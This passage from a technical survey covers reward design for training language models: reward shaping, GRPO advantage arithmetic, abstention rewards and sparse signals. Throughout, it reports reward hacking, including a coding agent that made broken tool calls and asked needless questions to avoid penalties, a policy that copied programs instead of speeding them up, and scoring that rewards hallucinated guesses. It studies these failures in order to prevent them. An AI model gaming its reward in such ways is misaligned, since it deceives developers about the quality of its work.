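Neither part of the transform worked alone. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the formula for the best policy. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores, because a cut-off at zero means something different for each prompt.

The log-sigmoid curve also changes the effect of adding two rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each answer's raw scores add up to 4.4, so both get the same total reward. The log-sigmoid rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the two chances, and that product is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgements are independent once the prompt and answer are known, the product is the chance of beating the reference on both. With β = 1,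 training on the log-sigmoid total makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely relative to the second as it was before.

### Bounded rewards against reward hacking

A log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have limits on both sides, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

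reward = average of σ(r - r_ref) over several reference answers

The sigmoid of r - r_ref is the reward model's estimate of how often the new answer would beat the reference model's answers. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so r - r_ref is usually near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the scores rise, the curve flattens, and raising them further adds less reward.

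Limiting rewards matters in PPO partly because of the value model, which learns to predict future reward by minimising squared error. Very large rewards make its targets vary widely, which makes its estimates unreliable and leads the policy to take overly large steps. Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of these targets, but the bound is loose (a million at their discount factor of 0.999), so the experiments are better evidence for limiting rewards.

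They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After one pass over the prompts, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each model's AlpacaEval 2 answers with the starting model's, with a correction for length, and to rate answers to MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench | Average answer length |
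|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within s of the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Min-max scaled | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Raw scores led to severe reward hacking. One model answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a string of loosely related technical words. Clipping rewards to between μ - s and μ + s also failed, because the running mean μ rises as the policy finds ways to raise its score, and the ceiling rises with it. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking. Min-max scaling has no fixed ceiling on the raw score, but a new maximum flattens the whole scale. Min-max scaling held up for one pass over the data and got worse during a second, while PAR stayed stable through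 both.

The near-zero win rates were measured at the end of training, and a developer who stopped earlier could have kept a better model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. It keeps the policy good for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. They also found that the reward model's estimated preference followed DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. PAR still gives a higher reward at 0.99 than at 0.8, but a response can gain at most 0.2 by going above 0.8.

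A second set of experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness data and four models. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero on raw scores but stayed stable with PAR, while Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO did slightly better with raw scores, at 0.84 against 0.81. DPO reached about 0.74 on Llama, better than online training with shaped rewards.

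### From a sigmoid to a verdict

The sigmoid in PAR can also be made steeper. With a cut-off c and a steepness k, the function

reward = 2σ( k(r - c) ) - 1

always lies between -1 and +1. The table gives its value for four scores.

| Steepness k | 2 below cut-off | 0.5 below | 0.5 above | 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -0.100 | -0.025 | +0.025 | +0.100 |
| 1 | -0.762 | -0.245 | +0.245 | +0.762 |
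| 3 | -0.995 | -0.635 | +0.635 | +0.995 |
| 20 | -1.000 | -1.000 | +1.000 | +1.000 |

In the first row, the rewards are nearly proportional to the distance from the cut-off, so they carry the same information as the centred scores. In the last row, they show only which side of the cut-off each score falls on. PAR, with a steepness of 1, lies in between, although its rewards run from 0 to 1 instead of -1 to +1. A developer can therefore choose any point between graded scores and two-valued rewards by adjusting the steepness.

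This logistic curve applies to the reward model's score, so an answer keeps the same reward no matter how likely the policy becomes to produce it. KTO instead applies its logistic curve to the policy's own log-ratio.

The cut-off matters more when the curve is steeper. Fu and colleagues tried a steepness of 3 with the cut-off three points above the reference score. Most scores are close to the reference at the start of training, and in that range this curve is about 2,000 times flatter than the same curve centred on the reference. The policy improved slowly at first and began to hack the reward later in training.

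The cut-off also determines which differences in quality the labels record. In the earlier example with an excellent, an acceptable and a bad answer, accepting the first two gave a best policy with probabilities of 0.18, 0.70 and 0.12. If a stricter developer accepts only the excellent answer, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31. The excellent answer is now the most common. But because the other two both earn -1, the bad answer is still more common than the acceptable one, as it was in the reference model.

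Averaging pass-or-fail verdicts at several cut-offs also produces a graded reward. With ten cut-offs at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a score of 0.8 passes eight, so its verdicts average 0.8 if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's average reward equals its probability of exceeding a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs.

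### Why 0 and 1 work like -1 and +1 in GRPO

In the earlier group of eight answers, GRPO gave the same advantages for rewards of 1 and 0 as for +1 and -1. To see why, suppose a share p of the answers in a group earns the higher value h and the rest earn the lower value l. The group mean is l + p(h - l), and the standard deviation is (h - l) · √(p(1 - p)). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

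advantage of an accepted answer = √( (1 - p) / p )

advantage of a rejected answer = -√( p / (1 - p) )

Both h and l have dropped out, so any two values give the advantages in this table.

| Share accepted, p | Accepted answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +3.00 | -0.33 |
| 0.25 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 0.50 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 0.75 | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| 0.90 | +0.33 | -3.00 |

The rarer outcome always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. Fixed labels in a file stay at +1 and -1 whatever the policy's acceptance rate p, so they match the advantages only when p is one half. The formulas don't apply when all answers in a group have the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

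The choice of reward values matters in methods that subtract a mean without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, gives advantages twice as large for -1 and +1 as for 0 and 1. With a separate KL penalty, doubling the advantages has the same effect as halving β.

The two values also matter when a developer adds a second reward, even in GRPO. Suppose a length penalty takes 1.2 points off long answers. With verdicts of 0 and 1, a long correct answer gets -0.2 and a short wrong answer gets 0, so training favours the wrong answer. With verdicts of -1 and +1, they get -0.2 and -1, so training favours the correct answer.

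### The option of saying nothing

The two values matter most when the model can also decline to answer. Suppose an accepted answer earns a, a rejected answer costs b and saying nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for answering is

p · a - (1 - p) · b

Suppose a model receives a reward of a for an accepted answer, −b for a rejected one, and 0 for abstaining. If its answer is accepted with probability p, the expected reward for answering is pa − (1 − p)b, which is positive only if p exceeds b/(a + b). With rewards of +1 and −1, answering is better than abstaining when acceptance is more likely than not. GRPO can't remove this threshold by rescaling, because b/(a + b) is the relative position of the abstention reward between the other two, which doesn't change when all three are shifted and stretched together.

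Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied this idea to its Tab model. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes training the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The company releases new versions throughout the day and trains on the responses to them, so the data comes from recent suggestions rather than a fixed dataset. The rewards were reportedly +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of being accepted is above 25%.

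A KL penalty makes the threshold gradual. With these values and β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of showing a suggestion by 12 if its chance of acceptance is 50%, leaves them unchanged at 25%, and multiplies them by 0.22 at 10%.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Nearly all the suggestions it dropped would then have been ones users rejected. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. In the same situations, the new model would have made 79 suggestions, of which users would have accepted about 30 and rejected about 49.

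The calculation works only if the developer has assigned the right value to every possible outcome. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises posts for programmers, the agent learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both behaviours let it abstain in ways the developer had not intended. When an edit is likely to fail, any action that avoids the penalty has a higher expected reward than attempting the edit.

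The same arithmetic suggests why training can encourage hallucination, in which a model states something false instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a guess needs more than a 50% chance of being right to score higher on average. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

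A high penalty for wrong answers risks training the policy never to answer. The policy can learn to answer selectively only if it can distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. With a penalty of 3, a model that is right 40% of the time and can't make this distinction would average 0.4 - 1.8 = -1.4 per answer. It would score best by never answering, and once it stops, training has no new attempts to reward.

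### Experiments that change only the number of values

IoU is useful for comparing graded and two-valued rewards because it measures quality exactly. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained an image model to draw a box around an object, using three versions of the reward. The first was IoU itself. The second was 1 if IoU exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the third used a cut-off of 0.75 instead. Their method, TailRL, maximises the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs. With a two-valued reward, TailRL becomes MaxRL, an existing method that maximises the logarithm of the acceptance rate. The three training objectives therefore differed only in the values of the reward.

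The table gives the share of test images on which the model's box exceeded each IoU.

| Training reward | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 | IoU above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 if IoU exceeds 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
| IoU itself | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | about 0.39 |

Each two-valued reward worked as well as the graded one up to its own cut-off and worse above it. Sampling more boxes per image during training did not remove the difference, because a single cut-off gives barely acceptable and nearly perfect boxes the same reward.

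But a graded reward was not enough by itself. GRPO and RLOO also trained directly on IoU, and they did worse with 1,024 boxes per image than TailRL did with only 16 boxes per image. On the hardest images, where the object was tiny or almost filled the picture, their average IoU was about 0.30, compared with 0.49 for TailRL. TailRL gives more weight to quality levels that the policy seldom reaches, while the other two weight all levels equally.

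A moving cut-off can also recover some of the information that a single verdict loses. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) compares several cut-offs on images with more than one object. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse, as its boxes drifted among rough positions that all earned similar rewards. With 0.99, its boxes were more precise, but it learned much more slowly because it rarely earned a reward early on. The final schedule used 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. The model plateaued when the cut-off stopped at 0.85, and learned more slowly when it started at 0.9. An adaptive schedule based on the model's success rate had no clear advantage over the fixed steps.

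Graded rewards can help even when the final test has only two outcomes. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *REVEALER*, trained a model to decide whether an element of a prompt, such as a red car, appears correctly in a generated image. The model gives a score s between 0 and 1. In one version of GRPO training, the reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. In the other, it depended on the distance between s and the correct label. Accuracy was 0.796 with the graded reward and 0.775 with the two-valued one. The researchers attribute the gain to finer feedback, especially early in training, when correct decisions are rarer.

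These two rewards agree on what the best policy is. If an element is correct with probability p, and the graded reward is 1 minus the distance, its expected value is

p · s + (1 - p) · (1 - s)

This is highest at s = 1 if p is above one half and at s = 0 if it is below, and these scores also give the most correct decisions. The graded reward therefore changes only how training reaches these scores. Shi and colleagues' full system uses the squared distance, whose best score is s = p, so it rewards an honest estimate of uncertainty instead. The 2.2-point difference comes from one comparison with one 3-billion-parameter model, so its size may differ on other tasks.

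### When the extra values mislead

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained a small language model to make programs faster. The reward was 0 if a rewritten program failed its tests and otherwise equaled its speed-up over the original, so an exact copy received 1. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast on average.

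The graded reward scored copying well above a failed attempt, so a policy whose answers were compared with its own average could improve safely by copying. A verdict that accepted only faster programs would not have rewarded copying, but the policy would have earned a reward on just 2.1% of its first attempts. TailRL's result suggests that changing the weights can be better than discarding the grades.

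Partial credit can also go to wrong answers. Question-answering systems often use F1, which combines the share of an answer's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that it includes. If the correct answer is "Lake Victoria", then "Lake Superior" gets an F1 of 0.5 although it names a different lake. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent with F1 as one of its rewards. Training collapsed when F1 was the only reward, but not when the reward had several components. Without rewards for behaviour, the agent called its search tool far more often than necessary. The agent also found ways to exploit the combined reward, so Verma made the other components depend on a correct answer.

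The excessive searching is weak evidence against graded rewards. F1 measures only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize extra searches, and a plain verdict of correct or incorrect wouldn't either. The collapse with F1 alone is closer to a test of the reward, but the comparison there is between one reward component and several, rather than between many reward values and two.

Judge models raise a different problem, since nobody can measure the quality of a chat answer as exactly as the overlap of two boxes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reportedly found that pairwise verdicts worked better as rewards than pointwise scores or preference logits for the open-weight model Beam. A pointwise score rates one answer alone, while a preference logit expresses how strongly the judge favours one answer over another. Going from pointwise scores to pairwise verdicts changes both the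 judge's input and the number of possible reward values. The comparison with preference logits is more informative here, because both rewards come from comparing two answers and differ mainly in whether they keep the judge's degree of confidence.

GRPO can amplify small errors in a judge's scores. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge gives them 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of -1.34, -0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. PAR would hardly help, because a sigmoid is almost straight over such a short range and the division stretches the differences out again. A verdict with a cut-off at 4 would accept all four answers and leave the policy unchanged, but a cut-off at 5.15 would turn the same errors into advantages of +1 for two answers and -1 for the other two.

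## Sparse signals: too few successes and one number per answer

Scoring only the finished answer can give the policy too little to learn from in two ways. On a hard problem, the policy may write eight solutions and have the checker reject them all, with no indication of what a better solution would look like. When the checker accepts a 300-token solution, the policy still doesn't learn which tokens made it good. Researchers call both situations sparse reward.

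An ordinary reward model helps when successes are rare because it can score eight rejected solutions differently, so the policy can move towards the least bad of them. But it still gives each answer a single number, after the last token. Fixed labels on preference pairs also help when successes are rare, since every pair contains an accepted answer, even if the policy was unlikely to write it. However, each label still covers a whole answer.

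### Groups with identical verdicts

Suppose the policy has an acceptance rate of p on a prompt and writes G answers independently. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 - p)^G, so the chance of identical verdicts is

p^G + (1 - p)^G

| Acceptance rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
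| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.005 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 73% |

Swapping p and 1 - p doesn't change the formula, so a prompt the policy gets right 95% of the time produces as many groups with identical labels as one it gets right 5% of the time.

A group whose answers all fail gives GRPO no training signal, because every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't change this. If the mean weren't subtracted either, eight rewards of -1 would push down the probability of all eight answers. But the expected value of ∇ log π over the policy's own answers is zero, so these updates are mostly noise when nearly every answer fails.

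Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how the update depends on the split. If k of the G answers pass, the GRPO update for that prompt is

( √(k(G - k)) / G ) · ( average of ∇ log π over accepted answers - average of ∇ log π over rejected answers )

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the verdicts. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 with four accepted answers, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none or all eight. A single success therefore gives the update two thirds of its maximum weight.

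Bay and Yearick applied the identical-verdict formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical verdicts. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave a figure within two percentage points. In some of these groups every answer is correct, which matters less because the policy has little left to learn on those problems.

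### Pass-or-fail rewards at low acceptance rates

The same pass-or-fail reward can work on one task and fail on another. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to show the solutions to puzzles, using groups of 16 videos. A program gave each video 1 if it solved the puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% in 1,000 steps. On FlowFree, where the player joins matching coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing, the success rate started at 2.4% and ended at 2.5%.

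They also trained with partial credit. For FlowFree, the reward was a weighted sum of four measures: whether the given dots stayed in place, whether the cells of each colour were connected, how much of the grid the paths filled and how many paths were valid. The success rate rose to 7.9%. On mazes, the success rate with partial credit was 72.2%, no better than with the pass-or-fail reward.

The formula only partly explains the failure on FlowFree. If the model had solved each puzzle 2.4% of the time, 68% of the groups would have had identical verdicts, and it could have learned from the remaining third. But puzzles differ in difficulty, so the successes may have come mostly from a few easy ones. Any spread in difficulty makes identical verdicts more common than they would be if every puzzle had the average success rate. For example, if half the prompts have a success rate of 10% and the model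 never solves the other half, 72% of groups of eight have identical verdicts, compared with 66% if every prompt has a success rate of 5%.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting rate more directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing an exact quotation from a film. Qwen2-7B did so 3.5% of the time before training. Its rate barely changed for about 40 steps, then climbed to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.3% to 0.7%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, either in 10,000 samples before training or afterwards.

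A reward based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate to nearly 50%. But the pass-or-fail reward gave more exact matches when the model already produced the quotation often after being fine-tuned on it. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gave too little extra reward for getting the text exactly right.

Strict criteria can make successes rare even when many answers are good. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about heart health. Each question had a rubric listing what the answer should or shouldn't contain, and a judge model checked each item separately. The researchers collected 6,000 answers from training, in 1,000 groups of six, and calculated what several reward functions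 would have given them. Only 21 answers (0.35%) satisfied the whole rubric and would have passed, so at least 979 groups would have contained no success. Some of the failed answers had earned around 90% of the available points.

With partial credit, 62.2% of the answers earned a reward above zero. Training with two versions of such a reward raised accuracy on a separate set of 500 questions from 36.2% to about 50%. Ahmadi and colleagues did not report a model trained on the pass-or-fail reward, so although the experiment shows how rare its signal would have been, we can't tell how badly training would have gone. Partial credit alone did not ensure a large gain, since training with two other graded rewards, a weighted sum with fixed weights and a single overall rating from the judge, raised accuracy to only 39.6% and 41.2%.

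In another case, a pass-or-fail reward produced no training signal. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about past conversations, using groups of four, the largest that fitted on their single graphics processor. The reward was 1 for an answer that exactly matched the stored one, and it stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. A reward based on word overlap, measured by F1, averaged 0.23 by step 5.

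Part of the problem was the exact-match rule. One of their later models was asked which music service the user had been listening to, and it correctly named Spotify in a full sentence. The stored answer was the single word "Spotify", so the sentence would have scored 0 under exact match and about 0.13 under F1. The gains from training on F1 were small, at most 0.014 on either of two benchmarks. He and colleagues suggest that exact match might work with groups of about 128 attempts, but they did not test this. If the model produced an exact match once in 1,000 attempts, only 12% of such groups would contain a success.

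The effect of partial credit can also depend on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order, with eight attempts per document. One reward gave credit for each paragraph in the right place, and the other only for a perfect order. A random order of eight paragraphs has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place and earns 1/8 under the first reward.

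On the long-context benchmark RULER, LLaMA-3.1-8B did about equally well with either reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-1M did much worse with the all-or-nothing reward. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare successes made Qwen's training unstable. Their training schedule probably reduced the problem for both models, because it began with two missing paragraphs, which a random guess orders correctly half the time.

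These failures also occur with PPO. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained GPT-2 models with PPO on five small tasks, such as naming the opposite of an adjective. A reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for all others stayed near zero over 100,000 attempts per task. A graded reward, which measured how similar each output was to GPT-4o mini's answer, rose on all five tasks. But similarity was both the reward and the measure of progress, so the rise doesn't show how many outputs became correct.

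### Larger groups, fewer prompts and supplied answers

The simplest remedy is to sample more answers. A group needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of at least one success if the acceptance rate is 5%, and 855 if it is 0.35%, as in the medical example. Even a group with both successes and failures may be too small, because small groups estimate the acceptance rate poorly. Bay and Yearick calculated how many answers a group needs for its expected update to reach 95% of the strength that an unlimited group would give: 11 at an acceptance rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Using one group size for every prompt therefore produces too many answers for prompts of medium difficulty and too few for hard ones.

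More answers take proportionally more time to generate. Zhu and colleagues found that results on mazes improved as groups grew to 16 videos, with smaller gains beyond that. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) gets more from the same number of answers by making the samples in a group less alike, and reports fewer groups with identical verdicts throughout training.

Developers can also drop the prompts that produce no signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates answers for more prompts than it needs and discards the groups with identical verdicts. This fills the batch with useful groups, but the computation used on the discarded ones is still wasted. With an acceptance rate of 5% and groups of eight, DAPO would generate about three groups, or 24 answers, for each one it kept. The method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids much of this waste by predicting each prompt's difficulty first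 and generating answers only for prompts with an intermediate predicted success rate. GRESO, as described in *EP-GRPO* (2026), skips prompts based on their rewards earlier in training. These filters free computation for other prompts, but they don't teach the policy to solve the problems it always fails.

If a correct answer is available, the trainer can add it to a failed group. *EmoGavel* (2026) does this for questions with two possible outputs. When all the policy's outputs are wrong, it gives each of them an advantage of -u and adds the correct output with an advantage of +u, where u is larger when the model has less confidence in the correct output. This brings fixed positive and negative labels into GRPO, including a positive label on an answer that the policy did not write. With eight wrong outputs, the negative advantages add up to eight times the size of the positive one, so the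 KL penalty that *EmoGavel* keeps in the loss may matter more here than in an ordinary group. The correct output is easy to supply when only two outputs are possible, but a hard mathematics problem needs a full worked solution.

Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers before reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the quotation experiment, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate from 0.5% to 14%, and pass-or-fail training then raised it to 98.7%.

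### Combining verdicts with a reward model

A reward model can supply the missing differences within a failed group without anyone designing partial credit for each task. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined one with a checking program in a method called HERO. The program first sorts the answers into right and wrong. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores to a number u between 0, for the lowest score, and 1, for the highest. The rewards are

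wrong answer: -α + 2αu

right answer: (1 - β) + 2βu

With α = β = 0.05, wrong answers receive rewards between -0.05 and +0.05, and right answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can reorder answers within each group, but it can never rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Suppose a group consists of four wrong answers with reward-model scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. HERO gives them almost equal rewards of -0.05, -0.025, +0.025 and +0.05. But GRPO divides these rewards by their standard deviation, and the advantages become -1.26, -0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. These are as large as the advantages in a mixed group, and they make two of the wrong answers more likely. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, all three wrong answers would have negative advantages. HERO's narrow bands therefore limit the reward model's influence in mixed groups, but not in groups where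 every answer gets the same verdict if GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Tao and colleagues tested HERO on Qwen3-4B-Base after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They trained the model on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could easily check, and separately on 2,000 whose answers were hard for a program to check. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two where GPT-4o judged the answers.

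| Training problems | Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Verdict only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Verdict only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. Its lead was largest after training on easily checked problems, where the verdicts were reliable and the reward model only refined them. On hard-to-check problems, it was 1.7 and 2.8 points ahead of the reward model alone. With OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model, HERO's lead after training on easily checked problems was smaller, at 2.0 and 2.3 points over the better of the two single rewards.

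Verdicts did poorly on hard-to-check problems partly because the program rejected correct answers. On 750 answers to problems with complicated answer formats, one widely used checker recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers. If a policy is right 20% of the time and the checker recognises only 38.6% of its correct answers, the checker accepts just 7.7% of all its answers. The chance that a group of eight contains no accepted answer then rises from 17% to 53%. A reward model with a low cut-off recognised 91.7% of the correct answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones.

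Adding the reward model's score to the verdict did not work as well. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verdict, the average on the easily checked benchmarks ranged from 55.9 to 58.7, about the same as with verdicts alone. When the two are added, a high score can outweigh a wrong final answer. For example, with weights of 0.5 each, a wrong answer with a score of 5 gets 2.5, while a right answer with a score of 2 gets 1.5.

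HERO depends on the reward model's ability to rank wrong answers. Tao and colleagues found that the model separated right answers from wrong ones with a median ROC-AUC of 0.92 across groups, but that is little evidence that it can tell a promising wrong answer from a hopeless one. A version of HERO that graded only the wrong answers, and gave all right ones the same reward, raised the average on easily checked benchmarks from 59.4 to 61.4. This is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the ranking of wrong answers carries useful information.

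HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues report that this weighting raised the average on easily checked benchmarks from 60.8 to 62.0. However, the weighting multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, and that number cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The improvement must come from a version of GRPO without that division, or from variation between runs.

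Using the reward model alone is riskier. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%, and was close to zero by step 150. The same reward model did not cause this collapse on easily checked problems.

### One number for hundreds of tokens

A verdict or score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts were responsible for the result. Under GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a policy solves an algebra problem half the time, but in one attempt it drops a minus sign and gets the wrong answer. The table shows how the chance of a correct final answer changes during this attempt.

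| Part of the attempt | Chance of success afterwards | Change | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 50% | | |
| Sets up the equation | 70% | +0.20 | -1 |
| Chooses a good method | 80% | +0.10 | -1 |
| Drops a minus sign | 10% | -0.70 | -1 |
| States a wrong result | 0% | -0.10 | -1 |

The changes show that the first two steps were useful and that the sign error caused most of the drop. The changes add up to -0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.5. GRPO instead makes all four parts less likely.

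Averaged over many attempts, though, the single number still gives the right update. For any token, the final reward is the sum of three parts: the chance of success before the token, the change in that chance due to the token, and the difference between the final result and the chance after the token. The first part acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. The third depends on what the policy writes later and averages to zero over all possible continuations, so only the change due to the token remains. In the algebra example, good setups also appear in successful attempts, where they get a positive advantage, while the sign error appears mostly in failures.

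In principle, therefore, a model can learn from long answers without step-level rewards, whose purpose is to reduce noise. If one token in 300 decides the result, the probabilities of the other 299 also rise or fall with every verdict, and it takes many answers for those changes to cancel. Clay and colleagues point out that a long conversation can involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in earlier reinforcement-learning successes such as Go and StarCraft. Verdicts on the final answer have still been enough to train strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1.

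PPO uses a value model or value head to reduce this noise. With rewards of 1 and 0, it estimates the chance of success shown in the table at each token, and the change in that estimate gives the token its own advantage. But the value model learns these estimates from the final rewards. If every answer fails, it learns to predict failure at every token, so its estimates don't distinguish one token from another.

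A reward model's score can also be divided among the tokens. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to divide it in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal state when it computes the score. If the score is 2 and the word "scattering" has 30% of the attention, that word gets 0.6. The shares add up to the original score, so without discounting each answer keeps the same total reward and the best policy doesn't change. The method needs no extra labels or training. However, attention shows only which tokens the network used, not whether they raised or lowered the score. If an answer scores high overall, an error that gets a lot of attention could receive a large positive share.

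Developers sometimes know in advance which part of the generation process matters most. Zhu and colleagues' video model produces a clip by removing noise from the whole clip over 20 steps, and the early steps determine its overall layout. With one reward per video, applying the policy update only to the first 10 denoising steps gave a success rate of 72.2% on mazes, compared with 72.3% for all 20, and cut the time per training step from 156 to 93.5 seconds. In text, no fixed part of the answer matters most every time.

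### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution instead of only its end. To create its training data, people can mark each step as right or wrong, or the policy can finish the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. The second method needs no human labels, but at eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra continuations.

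If the trainer adds up the step scores, ten steps scored 0.9 each total 9, while an equally good solution in three steps gets only 2.7. The policy could then gain reward by splitting its work into more steps. Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next avoids this, because the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, as they do in Ng and colleagues' potential-based shaping.

Clay and colleagues tested step rewards under nearly ideal conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME mathematics competition. A judge model checked for five intermediate results from the known solution and gave exponentially increasing rewards for reaching them. The researchers also created one starting model with extra training on the correct answer and another trained to suppress it. The table shows the share of 128 attempts that gave the right answer.

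| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Pass-or-fail reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
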